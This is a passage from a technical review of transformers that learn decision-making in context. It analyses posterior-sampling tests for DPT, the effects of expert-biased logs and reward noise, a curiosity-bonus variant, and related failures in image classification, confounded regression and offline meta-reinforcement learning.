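In the pricing problem, suppose the network charges 2.4 or 2.6 at random instead of 2.5. Expected sales under the two formulas now differ by 0.4. If sales have normal noise with a standard deviation of 2, each round gives an average of 0.02 nats of information about which formula is correct, so it takes about $\log 2 / 0.02 \approx 35$ rounds to gain $\log 2$ nats. Varying the price reduces revenue by at most 0.07 per round, much less than the 1.75 or 0.75 that the seller loses by staying at 2.5.

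Wang and colleagues describe this as a stylised model. It requires every action to be informative, and even then the bound grows linearly with $T$ unless the network's errors fade. In their experiments on multi-armed bandits, linear bandits, pricing and inventory problems, the trained transformers had lower regret than every benchmark algorithm over 100 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the transformers' knowledge of the training tasks and partly to their greedier behaviour, which helps over short periods.

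### Whether trained models fit exactly

Wang and colleagues also compared their transformers' actions directly with those of the ideal predictor. The actions nearly matched, but they differed more on more complex problems. Chen and colleagues developed formal tests for DPT that check two properties every posterior sampler must have. The tests don't require knowing the model's prior.

One property is sufficient-statistic invariance, the basis of their tests that sort a context by reward or replace an arm's rewards. For normal rewards with a known variance $\sigma^2$, the probability of a log $D$ in a task with means $\mu_a$ is proportional to

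$$\exp\left\{\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_a \left(\mu_a S_a - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_a^2 N_a\right)\right\}$$

where $N_a$ is the number of pulls of arm $a$ and $S_a$ is their total reward. The log enters this expression only through the counts and totals, so changes that preserve them leave the posterior the same under any prior. The same holds for rewards of 0 or 1, and for linear bandits.

A posterior sampler also has the martingale property, which means that its probabilities can change as data arrive, but the average change under its own predictions is zero. Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, and there is a 60% chance that arm B always pays 1 and a 40% chance that it always pays 0. A posterior sampler chooses B with probability 60%. If it pulls B, this probability rises to 100% in six cases out of ten and falls to zero in the other four, which averages 60%. If it pulls A, the probability stays at 60%.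 If a model's simulations of its own future raised B's probability on average, they would contradict its current probabilities.

Testing this requires a model that can generate rewards as well as actions, so Chen and colleagues trained two variants. DPT′ predicts the best arm and a reward from it, and GDPT predicts the next action and reward in logs from Thompson sampling.

Each invariance test used Hotelling's $T^2$, a version of the t-test for several quantities at once, to check whether the average change in the action probabilities was zero. Both variants failed every test, as DPT did. Most p-values were far below $10^{-10}$, but they do not measure the size of the effects.

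One can calculate a standardised effect size, $\sqrt{T^2/5000}$, by recovering $T^2$ from the p-value. This is the average change, in the direction where it is clearest, divided by how much the change varies between contexts. The table gives the range of effect sizes across context lengths, both tests, and offline and online contexts.

| Model | Normal rewards | Rewards of 0 or 1 | Linear bandits |
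|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 0.32 to over 0.53 | 0.27 to 0.44 | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| DPT′ | 0.13 to over 0.53 | 0.32 to 0.48 | 0.12 to 0.32 |
| GDPT | 0.20 to over 0.53 | 0.13 to 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.32 |

Chance alone would typically give 0.03 to 0.04, so the violations are real and mostly modest on this scale. But the scale is relative. If sorting typically moves a probability by one percentage point up or down, an effect of 0.3 means a consistent shift of about 0.3 points.

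The test also misses some violations. In the normal and 0-or-1 bandits, all five arms have the same prior, so a network that treated them alike would give each an average probability of 20% over many tasks, before and after sorting. The average change would be zero even if sorting strongly affected individual contexts. The rejections in these bandits therefore show that the networks' preferences for particular arms shift, for example towards arm 3, which a posterior sampler's would not. The size of the shift does not measure how much the order of rewards matters in a single context.

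The altered contexts are also unlike the training data. The chance that 50 rewards from random pulls arrive in ascending order is about 1 in $3 \times 10^{64}$. The replacement test gives an arm's rewards a standard deviation of up to about 0.58, compared with 0.3 in training. A model that fit the posterior exactly on every context, as the theory for DPT assumes, would pass both tests. A model that fits well only where it has data might fail both and still be close to the posterior on the contexts it normally receives.

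For the martingale test, Chen and colleagues fixed one starting context for each setting and had the model generate 5,000 continuations. DPT′ failed every time, usually with an effect above 0.53. But a perfectly trained DPT′ should fail too. It learns to predict rewards from the best arm, so in the two-arm example it generates a reward of 1 whenever it picks B, although the correct simulated reward would be 0 in 40% of those pulls. After one simulated pull, its probability for B would then rise from 60% to an average of 84%.

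GDPT does not have this problem, because it learns from rewards that Thompson sampling actually received. It passed only two of its martingale tests, both on rewards of 0 or 1, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094. Some of the failures were slight, with every effect below 0.1 when GDPT started from 50 pulls with rewards of 0 or 1. Each result comes from a single starting context, so it does not show how common the violations are.

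These violations do not necessarily reduce reward by much. GDPT was the variant that matched Thompson sampling's regret on normal bandits, and its offline choices were about as good. DPT′ also came close offline. Both models' action probabilities still differed from Thompson sampling's. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with the total variation distance, the amount of probability one would have to move between arms to make the two distributions equal.

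A model can deviate from Thompson sampling and lose little reward. Suppose Thompson sampling gives 75% probability to an arm with a mean of 0.7 and 24% to an arm with a mean of 0.5, while the model gives them 65% and 34%. The total variation distance is 0.10, but the model loses only 0.02 in expected reward in that round. If the two arms were equally good, it would lose nothing. Even if the model's regret on familiar tasks is as low as Thompson sampling's, Corollary 6.2 does not strictly apply to it, because it is not an exact posterior sampler.

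## Experiments with changed reward noise and unfamiliar tasks

The guarantee for changed tasks does not hold when a test task could never have occurred in training, so experiments are needed to find out how trained models behave on such tasks. Yang and Chen trained models on expert-biased bandit logs and then let them act in bandit tasks with noisier rewards.

### Three arms and rising noise

Yang and Chen's tasks have three arms with normally distributed rewards, and the training logs are the ideal and tricky datasets described earlier. The ideal dataset has an expert weight of 0.2 and noise variances from 0.1 to 1.0, while the tricky one has an expert weight of 0.8, a noise variance fixed at 0.1 and longer logs. They built the tricky dataset because they expected it to make DPT settle on an arm too early. Their networks were small, with four layers and 32 numbers to represent each input.

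Each model then played 1,000 new tasks at each noise level, starting from an empty context. Detailed results cover test variances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. All three are new to a model trained on the tricky data. They fall within the range of the ideal data, so for a model trained on that data the tasks are harder but still familiar.

The baseline is UCB with a bonus of $\sqrt{1/n_a}$, as in the earlier table of bandit algorithms. Yang and Chen found that it worked well across their tests. However, the bonus doesn't depend on the noise variance. It equals 3.2 standard errors of an arm's average at variance 0.1 but only 1.05 at 0.9. After any fixed number of pulls, the probability that an arm's average is below its true mean by more than the bonus is under 0.1% at variance 0.1 and about 15% at 0.9. Thompson sampling with the correct noise level would be a stricter comparison.

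### The curiosity bonus

Yang and Chen propose the Prediction-Powered Transformer (PPT) as an improvement on DPT. It adds a second network, which estimates the mean reward of every arm from the context and is trained to minimise the squared distance between its estimates and the true means. The policy network takes the context and these estimates as input and outputs a probability for each arm.

The policy's training loss gives it a bonus for choosing arms that the predictor gets wrong. Write $q_a$ for the predictor's estimate of arm $a$, $\mu_a$ for the true mean and $p_a$ for the probability that the policy gives to the arm. The loss for one context is

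$$-\log p_{a^*} \;-\; \lambda \sum_a p_a\,(q_a - \mu_a)^2$$

The left-hand term is DPT's ordinary loss. The squared error is the "curiosity" about an arm, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The idea comes from online reinforcement learning, where an agent can earn extra reward for visiting situations whose outcomes it predicts badly. An agent learning from a fixed log can't make such visits, so Yang and Chen put the bonus into the training loss instead. The true means are available only during training, so a deployed model cannot compute its curiosity and must rely on what it learned in training about which contexts leave which arms uncertain.

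One can work out what this loss rewards in the ideal case. If the predictor fits perfectly, its average squared error for an arm, given the context, is the posterior variance $v_a$ of that arm's mean. Let $P_a$ be the posterior probability that arm $a$ is the best. The loss is then lowest at

$$p_a = \frac{P_a}{\nu - \lambda v_a}$$

where $\nu$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. At $\lambda = 0$ this is Thompson sampling, and a larger $\lambda$ shifts probability towards arms with uncertain means.

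In the log of 114 pulls from the introduction to bandits, Thompson sampling chooses C, which has only four pulls, with probability 75%, and B, which has a hundred, with probability 24%. With $\lambda = 100$, the probability of choosing C rises to 90% and that of B falls to about 10%. Yang and Chen recommend values between 100 and 500. Much larger values made training unstable because the policy neglected arms already known to be good. With $\lambda = 0$, PPT behaved much like DPT, so any improvement comes from the bonus and not from the extra input.

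Expert-biased logs distort the bonus too, because the predictor trains on the same logs as the policy. Suppose a deployed model has pulled B three times in a row and has learned that B's mean is 0.2. As calculated earlier for an expert weight of 0.8, the ideal predictor for expert logs then assigns a 99% probability to B being the best arm, and so almost as high a probability to A and C having means below 0.2. This reduces the variance it assigns to A's mean from the correct 0.083 to 0.006. The bonus still raises the probability of leaving B in the next round from 1% to 21% with $\lambda = 200$, and to 67% with $\lambda = 500$. It can therefore break the lock-in without correcting the false inference that caused it.

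### Smaller degradation, up to a point

Yang and Chen found that DPT's regret rose more steeply with the test variance than PPT's. The difference was small after training on the ideal data and pronounced after training on the tricky data. Increasing the curiosity weight made regret rise less steeply, made total regret more consistent across tasks and improved the predictor's estimates during play, as one would expect from a policy that samples more arms.

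Yang and Chen define degradation as the regret at a given reward variance minus the regret at a low reward variance. A method can do well on this measure by starting out worse. If one model's regret rises from 10 to 25 and another's from 14 to 26, the second has degraded less but has higher regret at both variances. Yang and Chen address this by reporting that moderate curiosity reduces performance only slightly on familiar tasks. They do not report repeating the training with different random seeds, and averaging over 1,000 tasks cannot remove the effect of chance in a single training run.

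As the test variance rose further, PPT's advantage shrank and its regret approached DPT's. This is partly because noisy tasks leave little room for any method to do better. If two arms' means differ by 0.3, a player needs about 9 pulls of each for the gap to exceed two standard errors at variance 0.1, and about 80 at variance 0.9. Exploration then takes longer to improve rewards, and every method's expected loss per round moves towards 0.25, the loss from choosing at random.

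The model may also stop exploring too soon when rewards are noisier than in its training data. After ten pulls, the average reward of an arm has an expected squared error of 0.01 at variance 0.1 and 0.09 at variance 0.9. A policy that learned how much to explore only from the lower-variance rewards would stop exploring the arm after the same number of pulls in both cases.

Yang and Chen call their experiments a proof of concept and say that curiosity cannot fully replace exploratory data. They consider modeling the posterior uncertainty in every round the principled solution. PPT takes about twice as much compute to train and run as DPT if its two networks are the same size, although a trained predictor can be reused.

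### A proxy for the true means

PPT's need for the true mean of every arm is a larger obstacle outside simulations. Yang and Chen therefore also trained it with an estimate computed from each complete log. The printed formula is

$$\hat c_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j\,\mathbf{1}\{a_j = i\}$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds in the log. An average reward would divide by the number of times that arm $i$ was pulled. Dividing by all rounds gives the average reward multiplied by the arm's share of the pulls, so the estimate mixes quality with frequency.

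In a log of 150 pulls at an expert weight of 0.8, the best arm gets 130 pulls on average and the others get 10 each. If the true means are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the formula gives about 0.61, 0.03 and 0.02. The curiosity bonus would also mostly encourage pulls of the arm that the expert favoured rather than the neglected ones, because the same error about an arm's mean would count $(130/10)^2 = 169$ times as much for the favoured arm as for a neglected one.

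Models trained with the proxy did about as well as those trained with the true means, and sometimes slightly better. This is encouraging for practical use if the formula is a misprint for the ordinary average. But if the experiments used the formula as printed, the gains are very unlikely to come from exploring rarely chosen arms.

### Separating expert bias from unfamiliar noise

DPT's greater degradation after training on the tricky data could come from the expert weight, the range of noise or the length of the logs. An experiment with four training sets, all with logs of the same length, would separate the effect of expert bias from that of the range of noise.

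| Expert weight | Training variance fixed at 0.1 | Training variance from 0.1 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | new dataset | like the ideal dataset |
| 0.8 | like the tricky dataset | new dataset |

The experimenter would train several models on each dataset and test all of them online at reward variances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The experimenter should subtract the regret of Thompson sampling with the correct variance from each model's regret, since this removes the part of the increase that higher variance causes even when the variance is known.

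If expert bias alone causes the failure, both models in the lower row should do badly even at a test variance of 0.1, because a model can keep choosing its first arm even when the noise hasn't changed. If the narrow range of noise alone causes it, both models in the left-hand column should do well at 0.1 and fall behind as the variance rises. If both are needed, only the model trained on the tricky combination should fail.

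Lowering the smaller weight from 0.2 to 0 would make the comparison cleaner, since logs with a weight of 0.2 are still confounded. Another pair of datasets could put the weight of 0.8 on a randomly chosen arm. These logs would be as narrow as the expert's but contain no hidden knowledge, so they would show whether poor coverage alone can cause the failure.

### How noise alone can mislead

Noisy rewards can cause errors even without expert bias. Suppose a model must infer whether an arm's mean is 0.7 or 0.4, and the truth is 0.7. The model's inference uses a noise variance of 0.1, the only value in its training data. As in the earlier comparison of actions with rewards, a reward of $r$ then changes its log-odds in favour of 0.7 by $3\,(r - 0.55)$, which averages 0.45 per pull. This average does not depend on the true variance, but the standard deviation of the change is three times that of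 the rewards, so it grows from 0.95 to 2.85 if the true variance is 0.9 instead of 0.1. The table shows the results after ten pulls, starting from even odds.

| True variance | Average change per pull | Standard deviation per pull | Model favours the wrong mean | Model is at least 95% sure of the wrong mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 19% | 8% |
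| 0.5 | 0.45 | 2.12 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 2.85 | 31% | 20% |

A model given the true variance would favour the wrong mean equally often, because changing the assumed variance only rescales the evidence. At a true variance of 0.9, it would divide the evidence by nine and reach 95% confidence in the wrong mean about 0.03% of the time instead of 20%. Some of the extra regret in noisy tests is therefore unavoidable, and the rest comes from overconfidence. Overconfidence increases regret when a model explores by sampling from its own probabilities, because a model with 95% confidence in one arm tries the others only once in twenty rounds on average.

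Unlike the error from action counts, this error tends to correct itself as the model receives more rewards. The average change per pull is positive at every noise level, so a model that keeps pulling the arm will eventually reach the right answer. However, a few unlucky rewards can make the model abandon a good arm, and it then collects very little evidence that could change its probabilities.

Training on a range of variances largely solves the problem, because a model can estimate the noise from a few rewards. If the true variance is 0.9, the difference between two rewards from the same arm provides on average 2.9 nats of evidence for 0.9 over 0.1. A model trained on the ideal data can therefore learn to recognise noisy tasks and give their rewards less weight, which it could not learn from the tricky data.

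### Why the 2023 model coped better

Lee and colleagues also trained DPT at a single, low noise level. Their standard deviation of 0.3 gives a variance of 0.09, almost the same as in the tricky data, yet DPT handled changed noise about as well as Thompson sampling. Part of the difference may come from the choice of baseline. If Thompson sampling is run with the wrong variance, it becomes overconfident in the same way, so a model can match it without handling the noise well.

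The logs in the 2023 experiment also differed in that they favoured a random arm, so training did not encourage the model to use its own pulls as evidence. This makes expert bias a plausible cause of the greater degradation that Yang and Chen observed. But the studies also used different numbers of arms and different network sizes, so comparing them cannot replace the controlled experiment.

Counting alone cannot explain the results either. A model that ignored rewards would have the same regret at every noise level, about 0.25 per round in these tasks. The regret of DPT trained on the tricky data instead rose with the variance, so DPT must have used the rewards to some extent.

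The most likely explanation combines the two effects. Early rewards influence which arm the model favours, and its own repeated pulls then make it too sure of that arm. More noise makes those early rewards a less reliable guide to the better arm. If a model tried two arms whose means differ by 0.3 once each, then committed to the one with the higher reward, it would choose the worse arm 25% of the time at a reward variance of 0.1 and 41% at 0.9.

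### Other unfamiliar tasks and contexts

Wang and colleagues tested a transformer on a pricing problem with changed reward noise and found no sign of failure. In each round, the transformer saw six features of the situation and set a price. Demand depended on twelve unknown parameters. They trained the transformer at a noise variance of 0.2 and tested it at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. It had lower regret than every benchmark algorithm at all three levels. Its regret was highest at 0.3, but the benchmarks' results fluctuated similarly, and Wang and colleagues attribute part of the variation to the difficulty of the tasks.

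This is a much milder test. Raising the reward variance from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the standard deviation by 22%, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 triples the standard deviation. The transformer had also trained partly on histories it generated itself, which ordinary DPT training does not include. The result is good evidence that small changes in noise need not cause failure, but it provides little evidence about large changes or expert-biased logs.

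Wang and colleagues also changed the mixture of tasks. They trained the transformer on pricing and inventory problems in which demand was equally likely to follow a linear or a quadratic formula, then tested it on each type separately. Averaged over 100 runs, the transformer had lower regret than every benchmark in each case, even on linear tasks, for which the benchmarks had the right formula. Every test task was possible in training and at most twice as likely at test, so by Lee and colleagues' corollary, an ideal model's average regret would at most double.

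Lin and colleagues found that their transformers also generalised poorly to episodes with more rounds than in training. In an inventory problem, Wang and colleagues gave the model only the most recent rounds, both in training and at test. Its decisions stayed close to optimal when they extended the test from 100 rounds to 200. Limiting the input to recent rounds keeps it at the length used in training, but can also remove the rewards that led to the actions still in view.

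*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) tests models on changed contexts while keeping the tasks the same. It uses duelling bandits, where the player picks two arms and learns only which one wins. The training logs contained uniformly random pairs from 20 arms, without extra coverage of the best arm. The models still performed well when the contexts came from policies with uneven preferences or from DTS, a specialised algorithm for duelling bandits. This agrees with the theory for unconfounded logs, in which the source of a context does not change the right prediction.

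New arms can be harder than new contexts. In a structured bandit, the tasks share a hidden rule that links an arm's features to its reward. *Pretraining Decision Transformers with Reward Prediction for In-Context Multi-task Structured Bandit Learning* (2024) introduces arms that do not appear in other tasks, during both training and testing. As the number of new arms grew, the transformer failed to learn the shared structure. More tasks therefore help only if they share enough structure for the model to learn.

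### How wide the training tasks need to be

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how much of a task space training must cover before a model generalizes to the rest. They used linear regression instead of bandits. Each task is a hidden list of ten weights, and the transformer receives up to 50 examples and predicts the output for a given set of inputs. The weights define a direction in ten-dimensional space, so the training tasks can be restricted to directions within some angle of a fixed one. An angle of 180° includes every task.

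Models trained on angles below about 120° did well on new tasks inside the training range and worse outside it. Models trained on wider angles had low error on all tasks, including those pointing in nearly the opposite direction. Adding noise with variance 0.25 to the outputs moved the transition to about 135°. It stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of weights or used networks with two, three or ten layers.

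In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120°, and over 99% lie within 135°. In three dimensions, only 75% lie within 120°, yet the transition still occurs near the same angle. The distance between tasks therefore seems to matter more than the share of tasks that training covers.

The number of training tasks also matters. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models with different angles and between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Models trained on few tasks fitted their training data but failed on new tasks, even within the training range. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow range succeeded inside that range but failed outside it. Generalising to the whole space required both a wide range and enough tasks.

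An exact Bayesian predictor would not have made this transition. It assigns zero probability to tasks outside its training range, so at best it can select the task in that range closest to the true one. The transformers did better on distant tasks because they did not fit the Bayesian solution exactly. The same could be true of DPT at unfamiliar noise levels, where fitting single-variance training data perfectly would make it overconfident.

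A designer can also include rare, extreme tasks in the training data. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, show that the leading term in their bound on a Bayesian learner's error, after $T$ observations from a task $\theta$, is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta)}$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ is the density of that task in training. For a task five standard deviations from the centre, the logarithm is 13.4 under a normal distribution and 7.0 under a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. At two standard deviations, the normal distribution has the advantage, with 2.9 against 3.7.

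Their regression experiments followed this pattern. With unlimited training tasks, lighter tails gave lower error for small shifts and heavier tails gave lower error for large ones. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared, because a small sample contains too few extreme tasks to learn from. In a separate experiment on random processes, Azizian and Hasan found that strong dependence between successive observations increased the number of tasks needed. Cutting the number from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for a strongly dependent process but barely changed it for a weakly dependent one. Bandit histories are also dependent, since each choice depends on earlier rewards.

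Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, bound the cost of a changed task distribution in regression. Part of their bound is the error that the exact posterior prediction would make on the test tasks. The part that depends on the shift is proportional to

$$\sqrt{(\chi^2 + 1)\,\mathcal{E}}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the trained model's excess error on the training tasks, and $\chi^2 + 1$ is the ratio of a task's probability at test to its probability in training, averaged over test tasks. This average has the same form as the distribution ratio of Lin and colleagues, but it compares tasks instead of histories, so it does not grow with the number of rounds. If training variances are uniform between 0.1 and 1.0 and test variances are uniform between 0.85 and 0.95, the average is 9, and a sufficiently large and well-trained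 network can make the whole term small. If every training task instead has a variance of 0.1, the average is infinite.

In all three regression studies, the model receives examples it did not choose. Goddard and colleagues studied changes in the inputs, which they distinguish from changes in the correct answer to the same input. They cite earlier work in which transformers largely failed at the second kind of change even after training on diverse tasks. A DPT trained on expert logs encounters this harder change when it starts to act, so adding noisier or more varied tasks to the expert's logs would not correct its probabilities.

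## Evidence from prediction tasks, simulated control and language models

A model trained on an expert's bandit logs fails because it treats actions as evidence about the task, even when the agent that chose them had no special knowledge of the task. Researchers have found similar failures in image classification, regression, simulated robots and language models, but some have other causes.

### Spurious features in image classification

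An in-context classifier is given labelled examples and then predicts the label of a new one. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that such classifiers, when trained in the ordinary way, are prone to rely on features that predict the label only in the training data.

Harutyunyan and colleagues first experimented with Waterbirds, a set of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. The background usually matches the bird in the training images but is unrelated to it in the test images. They used an existing image network to turn each photograph into 768 numbers, then trained a transformer with 80 million parameters on two million sequences of 512 labelled examples. In each sequence, 10% of the birds of each kind had the wrong background.

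A rule based only on the background would be right for 90% of queries like those examples. It would misclassify every bird on an unusual background for its type, so its accuracy would be only 50% if all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore measured worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations.

After ordinary training, the model ignored its context, because every sequence came from the same task and the model could store the answer in its weights. Its worst-group accuracy was essentially the same with 512 examples as with two, and much lower than its accuracy on birds with the usual background. Harutyunyan and colleagues then shuffled the order of the 768 numbers differently for each sequence, so that no fixed rule would work. This made the model use its context, but it was still about five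 percentage points less accurate on the worst combination than on the usual ones.

The gap might have been larger if the image network had represented backgrounds more clearly. With 512 training examples, a linear classifier identified the background from the 768 numbers only about 65% of the time, compared with 95% for the type of bird. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore built a harder version, Waterbirds-severe, by adding a fixed vector to the numbers for images with one background and subtracting it for images with the other. The linear classifier could then identify the background every time.

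They also removed the link between bird and background from the training queries but kept it in the context, so a model that relied on the background would make errors during training. On Waterbirds-severe, this method did far better than ordinary training with the same shuffling. It also beat three conventional methods, including one designed to improve worst-group accuracy, at every context length.

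The cause is only partly the same as in the bandit. Ordinary training encourages the model to use the background, just as expert logs encourage it to count actions, because the shortcut also works on held-out data from the same source. But the photograph also shows the bird, so the background is more like the dashboard light in the driving example than like an expert's choice. The classifier also never adds its own predictions to its context, so a wrong prediction cannot lead it to repeat the error.

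Harutyunyan and colleagues next took the model that they had trained on ordinary Waterbirds with the changed queries and tested it on other tasks.

| Test task | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with the two labels swapped | about 2 points lower | about 5 points lower |
| Waterbirds-severe | 50% | 0% |
| Predict the background, with the bird as the spurious feature | 54.4% | 9.3% |
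| Predict the background, with bird and background unrelated | 58.5% | 41.3% |
| Tell bird species apart, no spurious feature | 99.7% | – |
| Tell amphibian and mammal classes apart, no spurious feature | 98.5% | – |

The scores on Waterbirds-severe exactly match those of a rule that uses only the background, even though the model had learned in training not to rely on the background in ordinary Waterbirds. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that it had learned to ignore one feature rather than to detect spurious features in general. The 58.5% is weak support for this, since even a linear classifier recovers the background only about 65% of the time. Information about the background also faded from layer to layer inside the network, which is stronger support.

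Training on many tasks protected the model against spurious features of the kind it had trained on, up to a certain strength. Harutyunyan and colleagues created tasks from 191 categories of living things and gave each task its own spurious feature by copying some of the numbers from images of one class into a minority of images of the other. On categories left out of training, the model showed almost no reliance on the spurious features and matched or beat the conventional methods once it had 32 examples. It also did well on Waterbirds but failed completely on Waterbirds-severe. When they varied the length of the added vector, the model worked until the vector reached about 40% of the average length of an image's own vector.

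### Hidden causes in regression

In regression, a hidden cause can affect both the input and the output. Suppose the output is $y = wx + \varepsilon$ and the input is $x = r\varepsilon + \kappa$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the hidden cause with variance $\sigma^2$, $r$ is the confounding strength, and $\kappa$ is independent noise with variance 1. A line fitted to many examples then has the slope

$$w + \frac{r\sigma^2}{r^2\sigma^2 + 1}$$

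If $w = 1$, $r = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the slope is 1.33, which is best for predicting further examples from the same source. But if someone sets $x$ independently of $\varepsilon$, raising $x$ by 1 raises $y$ by only 1. The right prediction depends on how $x$ was generated, as it does with the expert's actions.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning*, analysed what happens when a transformer trains on such data. They conclude that its predictions have a bias proportional to the confounding strength. Their theorems concern a single layer with a simplified, linear form of attention. The error in the weight that the network implicitly gives to feature $j$ has a lower bound whose leading term is, up to a constant,

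$$r_j \left(\sum_l r_l\right)\left(\sum_v w_v\right)\sigma^2$$

The term is proportional to $r_j$ only if the other strengths stay roughly fixed. Doubling all the strengths would quadruple it, and strengths with opposite signs can cancel, which does not happen in ordinary regression.

*Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning* compares the trained network with a reference network that makes unbiased predictions. This comparison is a weakness in the theory because the reference network's parameters contain the true weights of the task. These weights differ from task to task, so no network with fixed parameters could match the reference on every task. Part of the gap between the two networks also doesn't depend on the confounding strength.

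Wang, Zou and colleagues provide more direct evidence from simulations. They trained deeper, non-linear networks on data with different levels of confounding and measured the networks' prediction error.

| Confounding strength, relative to the standard setting | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with five layers | 0.280 | 0.370 | 0.475 | 0.600 |
| Error with seven layers | 0.320 | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.750 |

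The error rises steadily with the strength, but only slightly more than doubles when the strength quadruples. The larger network did worse at every level, so extra capacity did not remove the bias. But Wang, Zou and colleagues reduced the prediction error by about 60% with a small number of unconfounded examples. They first prompted the network with these examples and recorded its errors, then prompted it again with the errors in place of the labels.

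In this work, the hidden cause takes a new value for every example, as in the casino, and distorts the relationship the model is trained to learn. But an expert's hidden knowledge does not distort the rewards in a bandit log. The regression results therefore show that transformers pick up confounding from their training data, but not that a model treats its own choices as an expert's.

Transformers can also learn to correct for confounding if the context includes instrumental variables. These variables influence the input, have no connection to the hidden cause, and affect the output only through the input. In the casino, an example would be a recorded coin toss that sometimes decided which machine a player used. *Transformers Handle Endogeneity in In-Context Linear Regression* (Liang, Balasubramanian and Lai, 2025) shows that a transformer can carry out two-stage least squares, the standard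 method for using such variables, and gives guarantees for a way of training it to do so.

### Context shift in simulated control

The closest parallel to the bandit failure comes from offline meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents on logs from many tasks so that they can adapt to new ones. In a common design, an encoder network converts the context into a short numerical summary of the task, and a policy network chooses actions based on this summary and the current state.

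Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a training context $c_i$ from task $i$ as

$$p(c_i) = p(s_1)\prod_j \pi^i(a_j \mid s_j)\; R_i(s_j, a_j)\; P_i(s_{j+1} \mid s_j, a_j)$$

where $s_j$ is the state at step $j$, $R_i$ stands for the task's rewards and $P_i$ for how its states change. The factor $\pi^i$ is the task's own logging policy, and it plays the same part as the action factor in the posterior for bandits. At test time, an exploring policy with no knowledge of the task takes its place. An encoder that has learned to recognise logging policies will then identify the wrong task. Researchers in this field call the problem context shift.

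*Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Yuan and Lu, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to reach a goal on a plane. If the logging policy in each training task heads for that task's goal, an encoder can tell the tasks apart by the direction of travel and ignore the rewards. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the logging policy steps towards it 90% of the time. If the agent then takes three steps to the right by chance before receiving any reward, treating those steps as the logging policy's gives odds of $9^3$, or 729 to 1, that the goal is on the right. The agent locks in to a direction it took by chance, as in the bandit.

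In many control benchmarks, however, an ideal predictor need not make this mistake. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues note that the field commonly assumes deterministic rewards and state changes. In one of their tasks, a simulated cheetah must run at a target speed, which lies between 1 and 2 in training. Suppose the reward is minus the gap between the actual speed and the target. A reward of −0.8 at a speed of 1.2 then leaves only one possible target in that range, 2.0. As long as the logging policies sometimes stray from their targets, an exact posterior would identify 2.0 regardless of which policy chose the speed. An encoder that infers a target of 1.2 from the speed alone is using a shortcut, and its answer is inconsistent with the rewards.

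The actions can mislead even an ideal predictor when rewards are noisy or rare. This is consistent with *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes context shift as worse under sparse rewards because the context then contains few signals that identify the task.

Contexts can also be misleading because the logs cover too little. In an example from *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (2023), a robot must find the right path to a diamond, and all its training logs come from experts who succeeded. In a new task it tries the middle path, stops in front of a stone and fails. No training context contains a failure, so the encoder has never learned what a failure implies about the task. This would be true even if the encoder gave no weight to the choice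 of path.

Narrow logs can leave it unclear how tasks differ. If the expert always goes left in one task's logs and always goes right in the other's, the logs cannot show whether each task has a single goal or both tasks have the same two goals and differ only in where the expert went. Data from the same policy in both tasks would distinguish these cases. According to Yuan and Lu, Dorfman and colleagues provided such data by running one policy in different tasks and recalculating the rewards with the other tasks' reward functions. This requires knowing those functions.

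Ma, Zhong and Wang (2025), in *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same diagnosis to in-context reinforcement learning. They argue that most existing offline methods learn to approximate Bayesian inference for the training distribution, and that this is why they generalise poorly when the test contexts differ. Their alternative, Behavior-agnostic Task Inference (BATI), does not use a learned encoder as its posterior. It learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and looks for the task summary $z$ that makes the observed responses most likely. In outline,

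$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \prod_j P(r_j, s_{j+1} \mid s_j, a_j, z)$$

The product contains no probability for the actions, so it does not depend on who chose them. In the earlier bandit example with four pulls of B and two of C, a rule like BATI's would pick C, unlike the model trained on heavily biased logs.

Ma, Zhong and Wang tested BATI in MuJoCo, a physics simulator used for robot control. It handled out-of-distribution contexts effectively and outperformed the other methods, even when the environment was very noisy. The noisy tests are the most relevant to bandits, because a few noisy rewards are not enough to identify the task. BATI's advantage cannot be attributed entirely to ignoring the logging policy, because unlike the encoder methods, it also leaves out the prior over tasks and fits the summary to each new context.

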